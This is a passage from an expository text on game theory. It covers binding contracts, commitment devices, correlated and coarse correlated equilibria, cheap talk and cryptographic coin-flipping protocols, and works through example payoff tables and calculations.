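| **Agent 1 signs restraint** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Agent 1 signs coin** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Both agents signing the coin contract is an equilibrium, but so is both signing the restraint contract, even though the coin contract is better for both. Narahari gives another equilibrium in which each agent signs the restraint contract with probability 2/3 and the coin contract with probability 1/3. The expected payoff is then 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3 from signing the restraint contract and 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3 = 5/3 from signing the coin contract, so neither agent has a reason to change. They sign different contracts with probability 4/9 and both sign the coin contract with probability 1/9. Each agent's expected payoff of 5/3 is less than the 2 each would get if there were no coin contract and both signed the restraint contract.

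Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, compare the problem to an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They find it hard to imagine the two doing so without talking, but think it fairly likely if they can talk, even though nothing they say is binding. In Game A, talk would only need to convince each agent that the other is more than one-third likely to sign the coin contract, because above that threshold it does better to sign too.

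Talk helps less when the agents want different contracts. Agent 1 would prefer a coin weighted 5/6 in its favour, and agent 2 would prefer the reverse. Enforcement does not settle which contract they choose, so the agents also need a theory of bargaining. Zlotkin and Rosenschein used Nash's rule to weight their coins, and here it selects the fair coin if the agents would end up at (1, 1) without a deal.

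### Commitments that depend on other commitments

A signature is an example of what Kalai and colleagues call a *conditional commitment device*. Such a device chooses an agent's action for it, and the choice can depend on the other agent's commitment. A shop that promises to match any competitor's price uses such a device, as does a person who hires a lawyer with a known negotiating style.

Conditional promises can be circular. If two retailers each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements, since each price would have to be $50 below the other. Howard (1971) handled such problems with an infinite hierarchy of reactions to reactions. Kalai and colleagues solve them more simply by letting a commitment device respond to the other agent's device, but not to the action that device selects. If each retailer promises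 to go $50 below the price *printed* in the other's advertisement, both sell at $450.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the idea with a divorce in which both spouses face a prisoner's dilemma and can hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Each spouse does best to hire a flexible lawyer, whatever the other does, and the two lawyers then cooperate. A spouse can also decline to hire anyone, and then the other side's lawyer cannot know in advance what that spouse will do. They call a set of devices *voluntary* if it leaves both agents this option.

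Kalai and colleagues' main theorem is that every two-agent game with finitely many actions has a voluntary set of devices whose equilibria reach all the individually rational payoffs. They call it a folk theorem, the usual name for a result that many people in a field knew in some form before anyone wrote it down in full. In the best-known folk theorem, patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain the same range of payoffs. Those players don't need a lottery because they can take turns. Kalai and colleagues reach these payoffs in a single encounter, so their devices have to produce a shared coin flip.

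Each agent submits the correlated strategy it wants, a number between 0 and 1, and a fall-back action. If both name the same correlated strategy, the devices add the two numbers, drop the whole part of the sum, and use the remainder to select a joint action. For Game A's toss, a remainder below ½ could count as heads. Numbers of 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3, so the remainder is 0.3 and the result is heads. Suppose agent 1 always submits 0.7 to try to steer the result, while agent 2 picks its number at random. The remainder is then below ½ whenever agent 2's number is between 0.3 and 0.8, which is half the time. As long as one agent picks at random, the other cannot change the odds.

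If the agents name different correlated strategies, each plays its fall-back action. An agent that wants the deal chooses a fall-back that holds the other to its security level. Sometimes this punishment has to be random. In one of Kalai and colleagues' games, a copier wants to match a trend setter's style and the trend setter wants to differ, so each can hold the other to its security level only by choosing a style at random. A device that could respond to the chosen style would defeat the punishment, and Kalai and colleagues exclude such devices.

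Signed contracts can use the same trick even when no mediator tosses the coin. Kalai and colleagues imagine two people who both want something indivisible, such as custody of a child. Each hands in a sealed envelope containing the number 1 or 2. Under the contract, one person yields if the numbers match, and the other yields if they differ. Either can make the odds even by choosing 1 or 2 with equal probability, whatever the other submits.

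Under the theorem, the agents don't need a mediator to toss the coin, but something must still read their submissions and make each agent play the selected action. Kalai and colleagues describe their devices as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life, and they leave open who would supply them. The agents also have many equilibria to choose from, and they still have to name the same correlated strategy.

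With more than two agents, the punishers may also need a shared coin. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 each choose heads or tails, and agent 3 loses 2 if all three choices match and gains 2 otherwise. If agents 1 and 2 toss separate fair coins, agent 3 matches both only a quarter of the time and gains 1 on average. No other pair of separate lotteries can hold its average gain below 1. If agents 1 and 2 share one coin, agent 3 matches them half the time and averages 0. Kalai and colleagues extend their theorem to any number of agents by having the punishers choose their actions jointly. According to Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, players in a repeated game usually cannot do this unless they can communicate or have a common source of randomness.

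### When agents must be willing to agree to their own threats

In Gavan's model of negotiation, agents cannot rely on threats such as flooding the market at a loss. In each round, every agent proposes the action it would take, and the others see the proposal. If every agent repeats its proposal in the next round, the proposals become a binding agreement. Agents lose nothing by delaying. In equilibrium, an agent may propose only actions that it would agree to at some point in the negotiation, so it can threaten an action only if it would accept an agreement that includes that action.

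Gavan shows that two agents can agree on a joint action exactly when there is a punishment agreement for each of them that meets three conditions. First, each agent's action in its own punishment agreement must be its best reply to the other's action. Second, each agent must like the other's punishment agreement at least as much as its own. Third, the proposed deal must give each agent at least as much as its own punishment agreement would.

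In the duopoly, firm 1 will never agree to sell below its cost of 4, so the worst it can do to firm 2 is to produce 6 units. Firm 2's best reply is to produce 2, which brings the price to 4, so that firm 1 breaks even and firm 2 makes a profit of 4. Firm 2 can therefore count on at least 4 in any agreement. Its guarantee grows with its cost advantage. If firm 1's unit cost were 7, firm 2 could insist on its monopoly profit of 25. Under the commitment folk theorem, its guarantee would be zero in both cases. If the firms' costs are equal, the two theories allow the same payoffs, because either firm can then hold the other's profit to zero while breaking even itself.

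The same effect appears in an auction with three bidders, who value the prize at 6, 5 and 2. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid. The other two could hold the first bidder's payoff to zero by bidding 7, but they would be agreeing to overpay. Gavan rules out that bid, then the bids that make no sense once nobody bids 7, and so on. The highest bids left to the other two are 5 and 4, so the first bidder can guarantee itself an expected payoff of ½ by bidding 5 and tying.

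In Game A, Gavan's conditions allow (x1, x2) and (y1, y2). They exclude the coin toss only because agents in his model can propose fixed actions but not lotteries. He accepts the kind of threat that backs the coin contract, since both agents could agree to (y1, y2). In his model, an agreement can also last even though both sides would gain from changing it. If each expects the other to keep proposing y, neither gains by proposing x, because the other would not confirm it. Gavan finds that allowing side payments does not remove this problem, and suggests that it may help explain why trade deals keep tariffs that both sides would be better off without.

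### Where contracts fail to bind

All these results depend on an enforcer, and the three obstacles that Narahari takes from Myerson all affect coin contracts. One is that the enforcer may not be able to observe everything it needs to. In Game A, the result is (y1, y2) whether agent 1 reneges after heads or agent 2 reneges after tails. A judge who observed both agents' actions but not the coin would know that somebody had broken the contract, but could not tell who without a reliable record of the toss.

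Sanctions may also be too weak. Game A's coin contract needs only a fine above 1, because the loser gains 1 by reneging. The restraint contract needs a fine above 4, because either agent could get 6 instead of 2 by breaking it. A fine equal to the harm done to the other side would therefore deter reneging on the coin contract, where it would be 5, but not on the restraint contract, where it would be 2. However, better agreements are not always easier to enforce. Miettinen (2008), in *Contracts and Promises*, assumes that penalties increase with the harm done and finds that efficiency conflicts with the incentive to comply when each side wants to do less as the other does more.

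The remaining obstacle is that an action may involve a right that nobody can sign away. A larger fine or a better record of the toss would not remove this obstacle. If a parent willingly signed an agreement to settle custody by a draw, chose a number at random and lost, a court could still refuse to enforce the result.

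## What agreements without enforcement can achieve

Without a court or other enforcer, an agent will do its part of a deal only if that is its best choice when it has to act. What the agents can achieve then depends largely on what each knows at that moment, especially whether they have all seen the same coin flip.

### A coin that everyone sees

Suppose the agents agree on a plan for each possible result of a public draw. The draw doesn't affect the payoffs, so once the agents have seen the result, they face the original game. An agent will follow the plan for that result only if its part is a best reply to the others' parts. If that holds for every agent, the plan is a Nash equilibrium of the original game. The same reasoning applies to every result that can come up, so the whole deal is a lottery over Nash equilibria.

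Conversely, if every result of the coin flip selects a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by departing from the plan after seeing the result. The self-enforcing deals on a public coin are therefore exactly the lotteries over Nash equilibria.

Game B has three Nash equilibria. Two have payoffs of (5, 1) and (1, 5), and in the third each agent tosses its own fair coin and has an expected payoff of 2.5. In any lottery over these three, the two expected payoffs add up to at most 6, so the agents cannot both expect more than 3. A fair toss between (x1, x2) and (y1, y2) gives each agent an expected payoff of exactly 3. Weighting the coin only shifts expected payoff from one agent to the other: with a 60% chance of (x1, x2), agent 1 expects 3.4 and agent 2 expects 2.6. Game A has only one Nash equilibrium, (y1, y2), so the agents play it whether the coin lands heads or tails.

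A public coin can be valuable even though it creates no new equilibria. Moreno and Wooders describe two firms that must decide at the same time whether to enter a market with room for only one. A firm that enters alone gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both enter, each gets −2, and if both stay out, each gets 0. In the equilibrium where each enters with probability ½, each expects −½. If they toss a coin to decide which one enters, each expects 0, and the loser stays out willingly because it would get −2 instead of −1 by entering.

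Moreno and Wooders suggest that the firms could get some of this benefit just by talking. Each firm announces "enter" with probability ¾. If the announcements differ, the firms do what they announced, and otherwise each enters with probability ½. This would raise the expected payoff to −5/16. It is not an equilibrium with these payoffs, although they call it one. A firm that announces "not enter" gets −1 if the other announces entry and −½ otherwise, which averages −7/8, while announcing "enter" averages −1/8. Both firms would therefore always announce entry and end up at −½ again. A coin avoids this problem because it picks the loser, so neither firm has to volunteer.

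### Private recommendations

A mediator who tells each agent only its own part can hold together plans that would fall apart if the agents saw the whole draw. The condition for a correlated equilibrium is that for every agent *i*, every action *s*ᵢ the mediator might recommend to it, and every alternative *s*ᵢ′,

$$\sum_{s_{-i}} \alpha(s_i, s_{-i})\,\bigl[u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) - u_i(s_i', s_{-i})\bigr] \ge 0$$

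*s*₋ᵢ stands for the actions recommended to the others, and α(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) is the probability that the mediator selects that joint action. The bracket is agent *i*'s gain from obeying instead of switching to *s*ᵢ′, if the others obey. Dividing the sum by the total probability that agent *i* is told *s*ᵢ turns the weights into its beliefs about the others' recommendations, given its own. Nau and McCardle (1990) point out in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* that the inequality then means the recommended action has at least as high an expected payoff as any alternative.

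The unknown probabilities enter these conditions only in simple sums. A mediator can therefore find the best plan by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum subject to constraints of this form. In Game B, let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the probabilities of (x1, x2), (x1, y2), (y1, x2) and (y1, y2). If agent 1 is told x1, obeying instead of playing y1 gains it 5 − 4 = 1 when agent 2 was told x2, and loses it 1 when agent 2 was told y2. The condition is *a* − *b* ≥ 0. The full list is:

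| Recommendation | The agent obeys if |
|---|---|
| Agent 1 is told x1 | *a* ≥ *b* |
| Agent 1 is told y1 | *d* ≥ *c* |
| Agent 2 is told x2 | *a* ≥ *c* |
| Agent 2 is told y2 | *d* ≥ *b* |

The mediator wants to maximize the total payoff, 6*a* + 8*c* + 6*d*. Since the four probabilities add up to 1, the total equals 6 + 2*c* − 6*b*. The best plan therefore never selects (x1, y2), where both agents get 0, and selects the compromise (y1, x2) as often as it can. But *c* can't exceed *a* or *d*, so 3*c* ≤ *a* + *c* + *d* ≤ 1. The largest possible *c* is therefore ⅓, and the largest total is 20/3. Only the plan that selects the compromise and the two pure equilibria with probability ⅓ each achieves this total. It gives each agent 10/3, and no other self-enforcing plan gives both agents that much.

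Suppose the mediator tried to do better by choosing the compromise half the time and each equilibrium a quarter of the time. If the agents obeyed, each would expect 3.5. But when agent 1 was told y1, it would now think agent 2 was twice as likely to have been told x2 as y2. It would expect 3 from obeying and 10/3 from switching to x1, so it would switch.

A self-enforcing plan can also give both agents less than they would get in the equilibrium with separate coins. If the mediator replaces the compromise with (x1, y2) and again chooses each of the three joint actions with probability ⅓, all four conditions still hold, but each agent expects only 2.

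The best equal payoffs in Game B are therefore:

| Arrangement | Expected payoff to each agent |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium with separate coins | 2.5 |
| Public coin | 3 |
| Private recommendations | 10/3 |
| Binding contract | 4 |

The agents get 1.5 more with an enforcer than they do with separate coins, and they can get a little over half of that gain without an enforcer.

The size of these steps depends on the game. The Nash payoffs determine everything the agents can reach with a public coin, but very little of what they can reach with private messages. *Equilibrium payoffs in finite games* (2009) proves that, for any two-player game and any flat-sided region that includes its Nash payoffs, there is another game with the same Nash payoffs whose correlated-equilibrium payoffs make up exactly that region.

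Private messages can even help in a game with a single Nash equilibrium, where a public coin is useless. Nau and McCardle give this example:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | 10, 5 | 5, 10 | 6, 6 |
| **B** | 5, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 5 | 6, 6 |
| **C** | 10, 5 | 5, 10 | 0, 0 | 6, 6 |
| **D** | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 7, 7 |

The only Nash equilibrium is (D, d), which gives each agent 7. A mediator can instead pick at random among the six cells that give one agent 10 and the other 5, so that each agent averages 7.5. An agent told to play A knows that the other was told b or c, with equal probability. It expects 7.5 from obeying and at most 6 from anything else. If it knew that the other was about to play c, it would switch to B and get 10 instead of 5.

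### Why no message helps in Game A

When agent 1 in Game A is told to play x1, it obeys only if

$$\alpha(x_1, x_2)(2 - 6) + \alpha(x_1, y_2)(0 - 1) \ge 0$$

Both brackets are negative and probabilities can't be negative, so both probabilities must be zero. This means the mediator can never recommend x1, and the same calculation for agent 2 rules out x2. The only correlated equilibrium is to play (y1, y2) every time, which gives each agent 1.

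The argument applies to any *strictly dominated* action, meaning one for which some alternative gives a higher payoff whatever the other agents do. A message can change what an agent believes about the other's action, but here no belief makes x1 the better choice. This holds whether the message comes from a mediator, a coin or a cryptographic protocol that replaces the mediator.

Nau and McCardle arrive at the same result by imagining a bookmaker. An agent that plays x1 instead of y1 reveals that it would accept a bet exchanging the payoff from y1 for the payoff from x1. In Game A, the bookmaker wins 4 from this bet if agent 2 plays x2, and 1 if agent 2 plays y2. Nau and McCardle prove that a joint action can occur in a correlated equilibrium exactly when no bookmaker can combine such bets so that it never loses and wins if the agents play that joint action. This condition also rules out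 actions that make sense only if another agent plays a dominated action.

Game A's coin-flip deal is therefore worth 3 to each agent if it binds and only 1 if it doesn't, while the public toss in Game B is worth 3 either way.

### Committing before the draw

A *coarse correlated equilibrium* asks less of the agents, because they decide whether to commit before they learn anything about the draw. For every agent *i* and every action *s*ᵢ′, it requires

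$$\sum_{s} \alpha(s)\,u_i(s) \;\ge\; \sum_{s} \alpha(s)\,u_i(s_i', s_{-i})$$

The left side is what the agent expects if it commits. The right side is what it expects if it refuses and always plays *s*ᵢ′, while the others follow the plan rather than punish it. An agent that refuses must choose its action without knowing what the draw has told the others to do. Agents that commit must still be held to the plan, so this kind of agreement falls between a binding one and a self-enforcing one.

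Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg give a short proof that committing early adds nothing when each agent has only two actions. Suppose a plan is not a correlated equilibrium, so some agent would gain by playing y when told x. That agent could refuse to commit and always play y. It would then act as before when the plan would have called for y, and gain when the plan would have called for x. Since the agent does better by refusing, the plan is not a coarse correlated equilibrium either. This result covers Games A and B and explains why an agent in Game A could get 3.5 by refusing the toss.

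With three actions the argument fails, because an agent may want to replace different recommendations with different actions, and no single fixed action can match all of those replacements. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. A device picks one of the three shapes at random and has both players choose it, so they always tie. A player who refuses to commit before the draw faces an opponent whose choice looks random, and can do no better than break even. But after the draw, a player who has been told to play rock knows that the other will also play rock, and can win with paper.

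In rock-paper-scissors, the players gain nothing from the wider choice of plans, since one always wins what the other loses. Moulin and Vial introduced coarse correlated equilibrium for general games in 1978 to widen the range of outcomes that agents could reach. Early commitment can widen this range even where private messages don't. *Robust Quantitative Comparative Statics for a Multimarket Paradox* (2013) cites a class of games that have only one correlated equilibrium, though some of them have several coarse correlated equilibria.

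*Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026) gives an example showing that agents who commit early may even agree to play dominated actions. The same can happen in Game B if agent 1 has a third action, z1, that gives it 0.2 more than y1 whatever agent 2 does. The toss between (x1, x2) and (y1, y2) is still worth 3 to agent 1. If agent 1 refuses the toss, it expects (4.2 + 1.2) / 2 = 2.7 from always playing z1 and 2.5 from either of its other actions. Agent 2 has no reason to refuse either, so the toss is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though z1 strictly dominates y1. If the coin landed tails and agent 1 were still free to choose, it would play z1.

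This result depends on an agent that refuses the deal not seeing the coin. If agent 1 could refuse and still watch the toss, it would play x1 on heads and z1 on tails, for an average of 3.1. With a public coin, early commitment is therefore useful only if an agent that refuses has to choose its action before the toss.

### Intermediaries with and without threats

Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg apply these ideas to agents who let an intermediary, such as a platform or a cartel, act for them. An intermediary that cannot punish an agent for refusing can arrange any coarse correlated equilibrium. One that can direct the other agents against the refuser can arrange any individually rational plan, as a binding contract can. In Game A, an intermediary can get each agent a payoff of only 1 without threats, but 3 with them.

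The difference can be large in everyday competition too. Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 1. Each firm's share of the prize equals its share of the total effort, and a unit of effort costs 1. In equilibrium, each exerts ¼ unit of effort and ends with ½ − ¼ = ¼. If each exerted only 1/20, both would be better off, ending with 0.45. But a firm that refused this deal and exerted ¼ while the other exerted 1/20 would win five-sixths of the prize and end with about 0.58.

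Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg show that every such deal fails if the intermediary can't punish, including deals that rely on lotteries. Take any pair of efforts *a*₁ and *a*₂, and add up what the two firms would lose by following the plan instead of each switching alone to ¼. Written as a gain from following it, the sum is

$$\left(\tfrac{3}{4} - a_1 - \tfrac{1}{1 + 4a_1}\right) + \left(\tfrac{3}{4} - a_2 - \tfrac{1}{1 + 4a_2}\right)$$

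Each bracket is zero when the effort is ¼ and negative otherwise. So if a plan sometimes departs from ¼, at least one firm would do better on average by refusing it. The result extends to every two-player contest in which the whole prize is always awarded and there is an equilibrium that either player would be worse off leaving. The players can value the prize differently and have different costs of effort.

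An intermediary with threats could break this deadlock. If one firm refused the low-effort deal, the other could exert an effort of 1, and the refuser's best response would be to give up and get about zero. Both firms would therefore accept the deal.

In some games even threats change nothing. They made no difference to the drivers who had to pay for parking, because each could guarantee itself a cost no higher than that of paying, and every other arrangement cost them more in total. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg connect this case to the previous one by showing that a game with a single coarse correlated equilibrium in which nobody randomises can be converted into a game where threats are useless. For each joint action, the conversion subtracts from an agent's payoff what it would have got by playing its equilibrium action against the same actions of the others.

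Applied to Game A, this gives the following table:

| | Agent 2 plays x2 | Agent 2 plays y2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays x1** | −4, −4 | −1, 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays y1** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

An agent still loses 4 or 1 by playing x instead of y, so its temptation to renege is unchanged. But an agent that plays y no longer benefits when the other plays x. The toss is now worth −½ to each agent, so neither would sign the contract. The coin contract in the original Game A is worth signing because each agent gains so much from the other's sacrifice.

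### Whether a promise tells the other side anything

Following a self-enforcing agreement is best for each agent *if the others follow it*, but that doesn't explain why an agent should expect them to. Suppose the coin lands heads in Game B, and the agents have agreed to play (x1, x2) in that case. Agent 1 prefers x1 to y1 only if it thinks agent 2 is more than 50% likely to play x2, and agent 2 needs the same confidence in agent 1. The obvious way to create this confidence is for each agent to promise to comply.

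Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that such a promise may carry no information. His argument concerns games in which an agent wants the other to act in a certain way, whatever it plans to do itself. If a promise makes the other more likely to act that way, the agent will make the promise whether or not it intends to keep it. The other agent can work this out, so it will ignore the promise.

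After heads in Game B, this objection applies to the winner, agent 1. Agent 1 wants agent 2 to play x2 whichever action it chooses itself, because x2 raises agent 1's payoff from 0 to 5 if it plays x1 and from 1 to 4 if it plays y1. It would therefore promise to play x1 even if it had decided on y1 as a precaution. The loser's promise is more convincing. Saying that it will play x2 encourages agent 1 to play x1, and agent 2 would not want that if it secretly planned to play y2, since it would get 0.

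*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when a statement is credible even though making it doesn't itself affect the speaker's payoff. In its examples, a job applicant knows whether her ability is high or low, and a firm must give her a demanding or an undemanding job. If she would be happier in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie and the firm can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, so the firm learns nothing from the claim. A statement is *self-signalling* when the speaker wants the listener to believe it only if it is true. In Aumann's argument, the statement is about the speaker's plan instead of her ability.

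Farrell and Rabin accept that there is always an equilibrium in which listeners treat talk as noise. But they find this absurd when the speaker has no reason to lie, because people who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask whether the speaker has a motive to mislead. Even where Aumann's argument applies, they suspect that talk would "do a good deal" to help people coordinate. Farrell had earlier found the argument compelling if people choose their action before their message, but thought it much less clear if they speak before deciding how to act.

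Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested the dispute on 160 volunteers in Manchester. Each played ten rounds of a two-person game, choosing Red or Blue against a different opponent each time. Both players did best if both chose Red, but Red was risky, and both choosing Blue was also an equilibrium. In one version, a player who chose Blue earned the same whatever the opponent did, so Aumann's argument did not apply. In the other version, a player who chose Blue earned more if the opponent chose Red. In half of the sessions, both players first made non-binding announcements of what they intended to choose.

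| | Blue player indifferent to the other's choice | Blue player wants the other to choose Red |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose Red, without announcements | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both chose Red, with announcements | 70% | 18.5% |
| Choices of Red after both had announced Red | over 96% | under 50% |
| Choices differed, without announcements | 30% | 27% |
| Choices differed, with announcements | 13.5% | 47% |

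Players announced Red about equally often in both versions, but the versions differed in how often players kept their word. Where Aumann's argument applied, players broke their mutual promises more often than they kept them, even though a player who expected the other to keep the promise would have done best by keeping it too. Farrell and Rabin were right that talk would have some effect. It more than tripled the share of pairs in which both players chose Red, but it also made mismatches far more common, because some players believed the announcements and others did not.

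These games had no coin, and the players agreed on which equilibrium they preferred. A coin-flip deal is harder in one respect, because the loser would have preferred a different result. Its advantage is that neither the coin nor a neutral mediator has a stake in what the agents do next. Aumann's argument is about messages from interested parties, so it gives agents no reason to distrust the draw itself. Each agent still has to believe that the others will act on it.

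### Deals that a group would rather replace

The conditions so far cover only one agent leaving the agreement at a time, but agents who can talk beforehand might also leave it together. Moreno and Wooders call an agreement *coalition-proof* if no group has a self-enforcing joint deviation that benefits all of its members. A deviation is self-enforcing if no smaller group within the deviating group has a further self-enforcing deviation that benefits all of its own members.

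The second requirement matters in a prisoner's dilemma such as Game A. Both agents would prefer the coin toss to (y1, y2), but each would then go back to playing y, so (y1, y2) is coalition-proof. For two agents, the coalition-proof agreements are the correlated equilibria for which no other correlated equilibrium is better for both. At least one always exists. In Game B, the public toss is not coalition-proof if the agents can hire a mediator, because both would prefer the private plan with a payoff of 10/3.

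Whether an agreement is stable also depends on when the agents can reconsider it. In Moreno and Wooders' version of the game of chicken, each agent gets 6 if both give way. If only one gives way, it gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither does, both get 0. Suppose a mediator chooses with equal probability among the three outcomes in which at least one agent gives way. Each agent then gets an average of 5. Under a second plan, the mediator has both give way half the time and selects each of the other two outcomes a quarter of the time. This raises the average to 5.25, and the agents will still obey. Before the draw, both want to switch to the second plan. After the draw, an agent told to stand firm expects 7, the most it can get, and will not agree to any change. Einy and Peleg (1995) let groups reconsider only after the recommendations arrive, so they count the first plan as stable.

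With three agents, a coin shared by only some of them may be the only stable arrangement. In Moreno and Wooders' version of the heads-or-tails game, player 3 again loses two pennies if all three choices match and wins two otherwise, while players 1 and 2 each win a penny on a match and lose a penny otherwise. In every Nash equilibrium of this game, players 1 and 2 could do better by changing their choices together. In one equilibrium, they choose heads and player 3 chooses tails, so they could both switch to tails and win. In another, all three toss separate fair coins. Players 1 and 2 then each lose half a penny on average, and they could break even by both choosing heads.

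The agreement that holds without enforcement has players 1 and 2 follow one fair coin that player 3 cannot see, while player 3 tosses its own coin. Everyone then breaks even on average. Players 1 and 2 would lose by failing to match each other, and player 3 cannot gain by guessing. If player 3 could see the shared coin, it would always choose the opposite side and win.

Some games with three agents have no coalition-proof agreement. In an example that Moreno and Wooders take from Einy and Peleg, any two agents can act together so that one gets 3, the other gets 2 and the third gets nothing. Agent 1 gets the 3 when it joins with agent 2, agent 2 gets it when it joins with agent 3, and agent 3 gets it when it joins with agent 1. The three agents never get more than 5 in total, so under any agreement the worst-off agent averages at most 5/3. That agent can get 2 by joining with the agent that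 would get 3 from their partnership, and both would be better off. Moreno and Wooders show that neither would then break the new agreement. The same offer would break up even a lottery over the three partnerships, which is the natural fair deal, before the lots were drawn.

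## Producing a coin toss that neither side can bias

The deals described so far assume a fair coin. Two agents in the same room can watch a coin land, but agents that deal over a telephone or computer network have to produce the toss themselves. Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, illustrated the problem with a newly divorced couple who live in different cities and want to decide who gets the car. Bob doesn't want to call heads and then hear Alice say over the phone that she flipped the coin and he lost.

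Suppose the agents in Game B agree to play (x1, x2) on heads and (y1, y2) on tails. If agent 1 controlled the coin, it would choose heads every time, and agent 2 would get 1 instead of the 3 it expected. If agent 1 could only predict the coin, it would agree to a toss only when it was about to win. Both agents also have to see the same result. If agent 1 believes the coin landed heads and agent 2 believes it landed tails, they play (x1, y2) and both get 0.

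### One fair bit is enough

Neither agent has to trust the other's coin if both contribute to the toss. Each picks a bit, 0 or 1, without seeing the other's choice. They then add the two bits modulo 2, which gives 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. Game theorists call this a *jointly controlled lottery*. Kalai and colleagues imagined one that uses sealed envelopes in a custody dispute.

To see why it works, suppose agent 2 picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, while agent 1 picks 1 with some probability *p* of its own choosing. The result is 0 if both pick 1 or both pick 0, so

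$$P(\text{result} = 0) = p \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-p) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Agent 1's choice of *p* makes no difference. An agent that distrusts the other can therefore protect itself by tossing a fair coin in private and using the result as its bit. With more than two agents, the sum is still fair as long as at least one of them picks a fair bit independently, even if all the others work together.

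Agents can produce weighted odds by tossing a fair coin repeatedly. In one of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's block problems, agent 1 had to get the hard role with probability 1/8. The agents could toss three times and give agent 1 the hard role only if all three results were 1.

Adding bits doesn't work if the honest agent's coin is biased. If agent 2's coin gives 1 with probability 0.7 and agent 1 always picks 0, the sum is 1 with probability 0.7. *Jointly Controlled Lotteries with Biased Coins* (Solan, Solan and Solan, 2018) solves this by having the agents toss many times and keep a running score. If both coins land heads 70% of the time, the score changes by −0.09 when both show heads, −0.49 when both show tails, and +0.21 when they differ. If agent 1 always reports heads, the average change is 0.7 × (−0.09) + 0.3 × 0.21 = 0. If it always reports tails, the average change is also 0.7 × 0.21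 + 0.3 × (−0.49) = 0. The agents stop once the squares of these changes add up to a preset total. If that total is large enough, the final score is about as likely to be positive as negative, whatever agent 1 did, so the agents can use its sign as the coin toss.

### Committing before revealing

The proof for the jointly controlled lottery assumed that agent 1 chose its bit without knowing agent 2's. If agent 1 hears agent 2's bit first, it can pick whichever bit makes it win. On a telephone line, somebody has to speak first. In Blum's solution, Alice commits to a choice before Bob makes his, without telling him what hers is.

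In the simplest version, Alice picks a whole number *x* and sends Bob *f*(*x*), where the function *f* is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Bob guesses whether *x* is odd or even. Alice then reveals *x*, and Bob computes *f*(*x*) to check that she hasn't switched numbers. Bob wins if he guessed correctly. For this to work, *f* must give different results for different numbers and reveal nothing about whether *x* is odd or even. Blum warned that such functions might not exist, so his full protocol relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

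Bob multiplies two large primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and sends Alice the product *n*. Alice picks *x* at random and sends Bob the remainder when *x*² is divided by *n*. Four numbers below *n* have squares with that remainder. A quick calculation gives +1 for two of them and −1 for the other two. Bob guesses the result for Alice's number, and she then reveals the number.

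For example, if *n* = 3 × 7 = 21 and Alice picks 2, she sends 4. The squares of 2, 5, 16 and 19 all leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 21. The numbers 2 and 19 have the label −1, while 5 and 16 have the label +1. Bob can only guess the label, because Alice could have started from any of the four. To cheat, Alice would have to find one of the four with the other label, and anyone who knows one with each label can factor *n*. Here, 5 − 2 = 3 and 5 + 2 = 7, which are Bob's two primes. Blum assumed that if the primes had 80 digits each, factoring *n* would take even a thousand of the best supercomputers of 1980 more than five years.

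If Bob chose the wrong kind of primes, all the possible numbers might have the same label, and he could cheat by working out what it was. Blum therefore has Alice first test *n* with 80 random challenges. If *n* is badly constructed, Bob has only a 1 in 2⁸⁰ chance of passing them all.

### Quitting after a bad result

Alice knows who has won as soon as she hears Bob's guess, but Bob doesn't know until she reveals her number. If she has lost, she can hang up without revealing it.

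Whether this helps her depends on what the parties do after a broken-off toss. Suppose Bob then tosses a coin of his own and both accept the result. Alice wins the first toss half the time. The other half of the time she hangs up, and she wins half of the second tosses. Her overall chance of winning is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

In Game B, this would raise the quitter's expected payoff from 3 to 4 and lower the other agent's from 3 to 2, below the 2.5 it would get in the equilibrium with separate coins. If Alice could demand a new toss every time she hung up, she could keep going until she won.

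The parties could instead agree that anyone who hangs up loses. Alice then wins only if the first toss goes her way, so her chance is ½ again. But this rule needs enforcement. If Alice has the car, somebody must take it from her after she hangs up. In Game B, the agents may not need an enforcer, because if both expect (y1, y2) after agent 1 quits, neither can gain by playing anything else.

It can also be hard to establish who quit. Moran, Naor and Segev point out in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* that a cheat might control the communication channel and block messages. If silence counts as losing, Bob could win by blocking Alice's last message. Blum foresaw that Alice might claim Bob never sent his guess, or that Bob might claim Alice never revealed her number. He has both parties sign their messages so that either can take the other to court. The judge, whose work Blum thought a computer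 could do, collects the signed messages and makes the parties finish the toss.

### The limit on fair tosses between two parties

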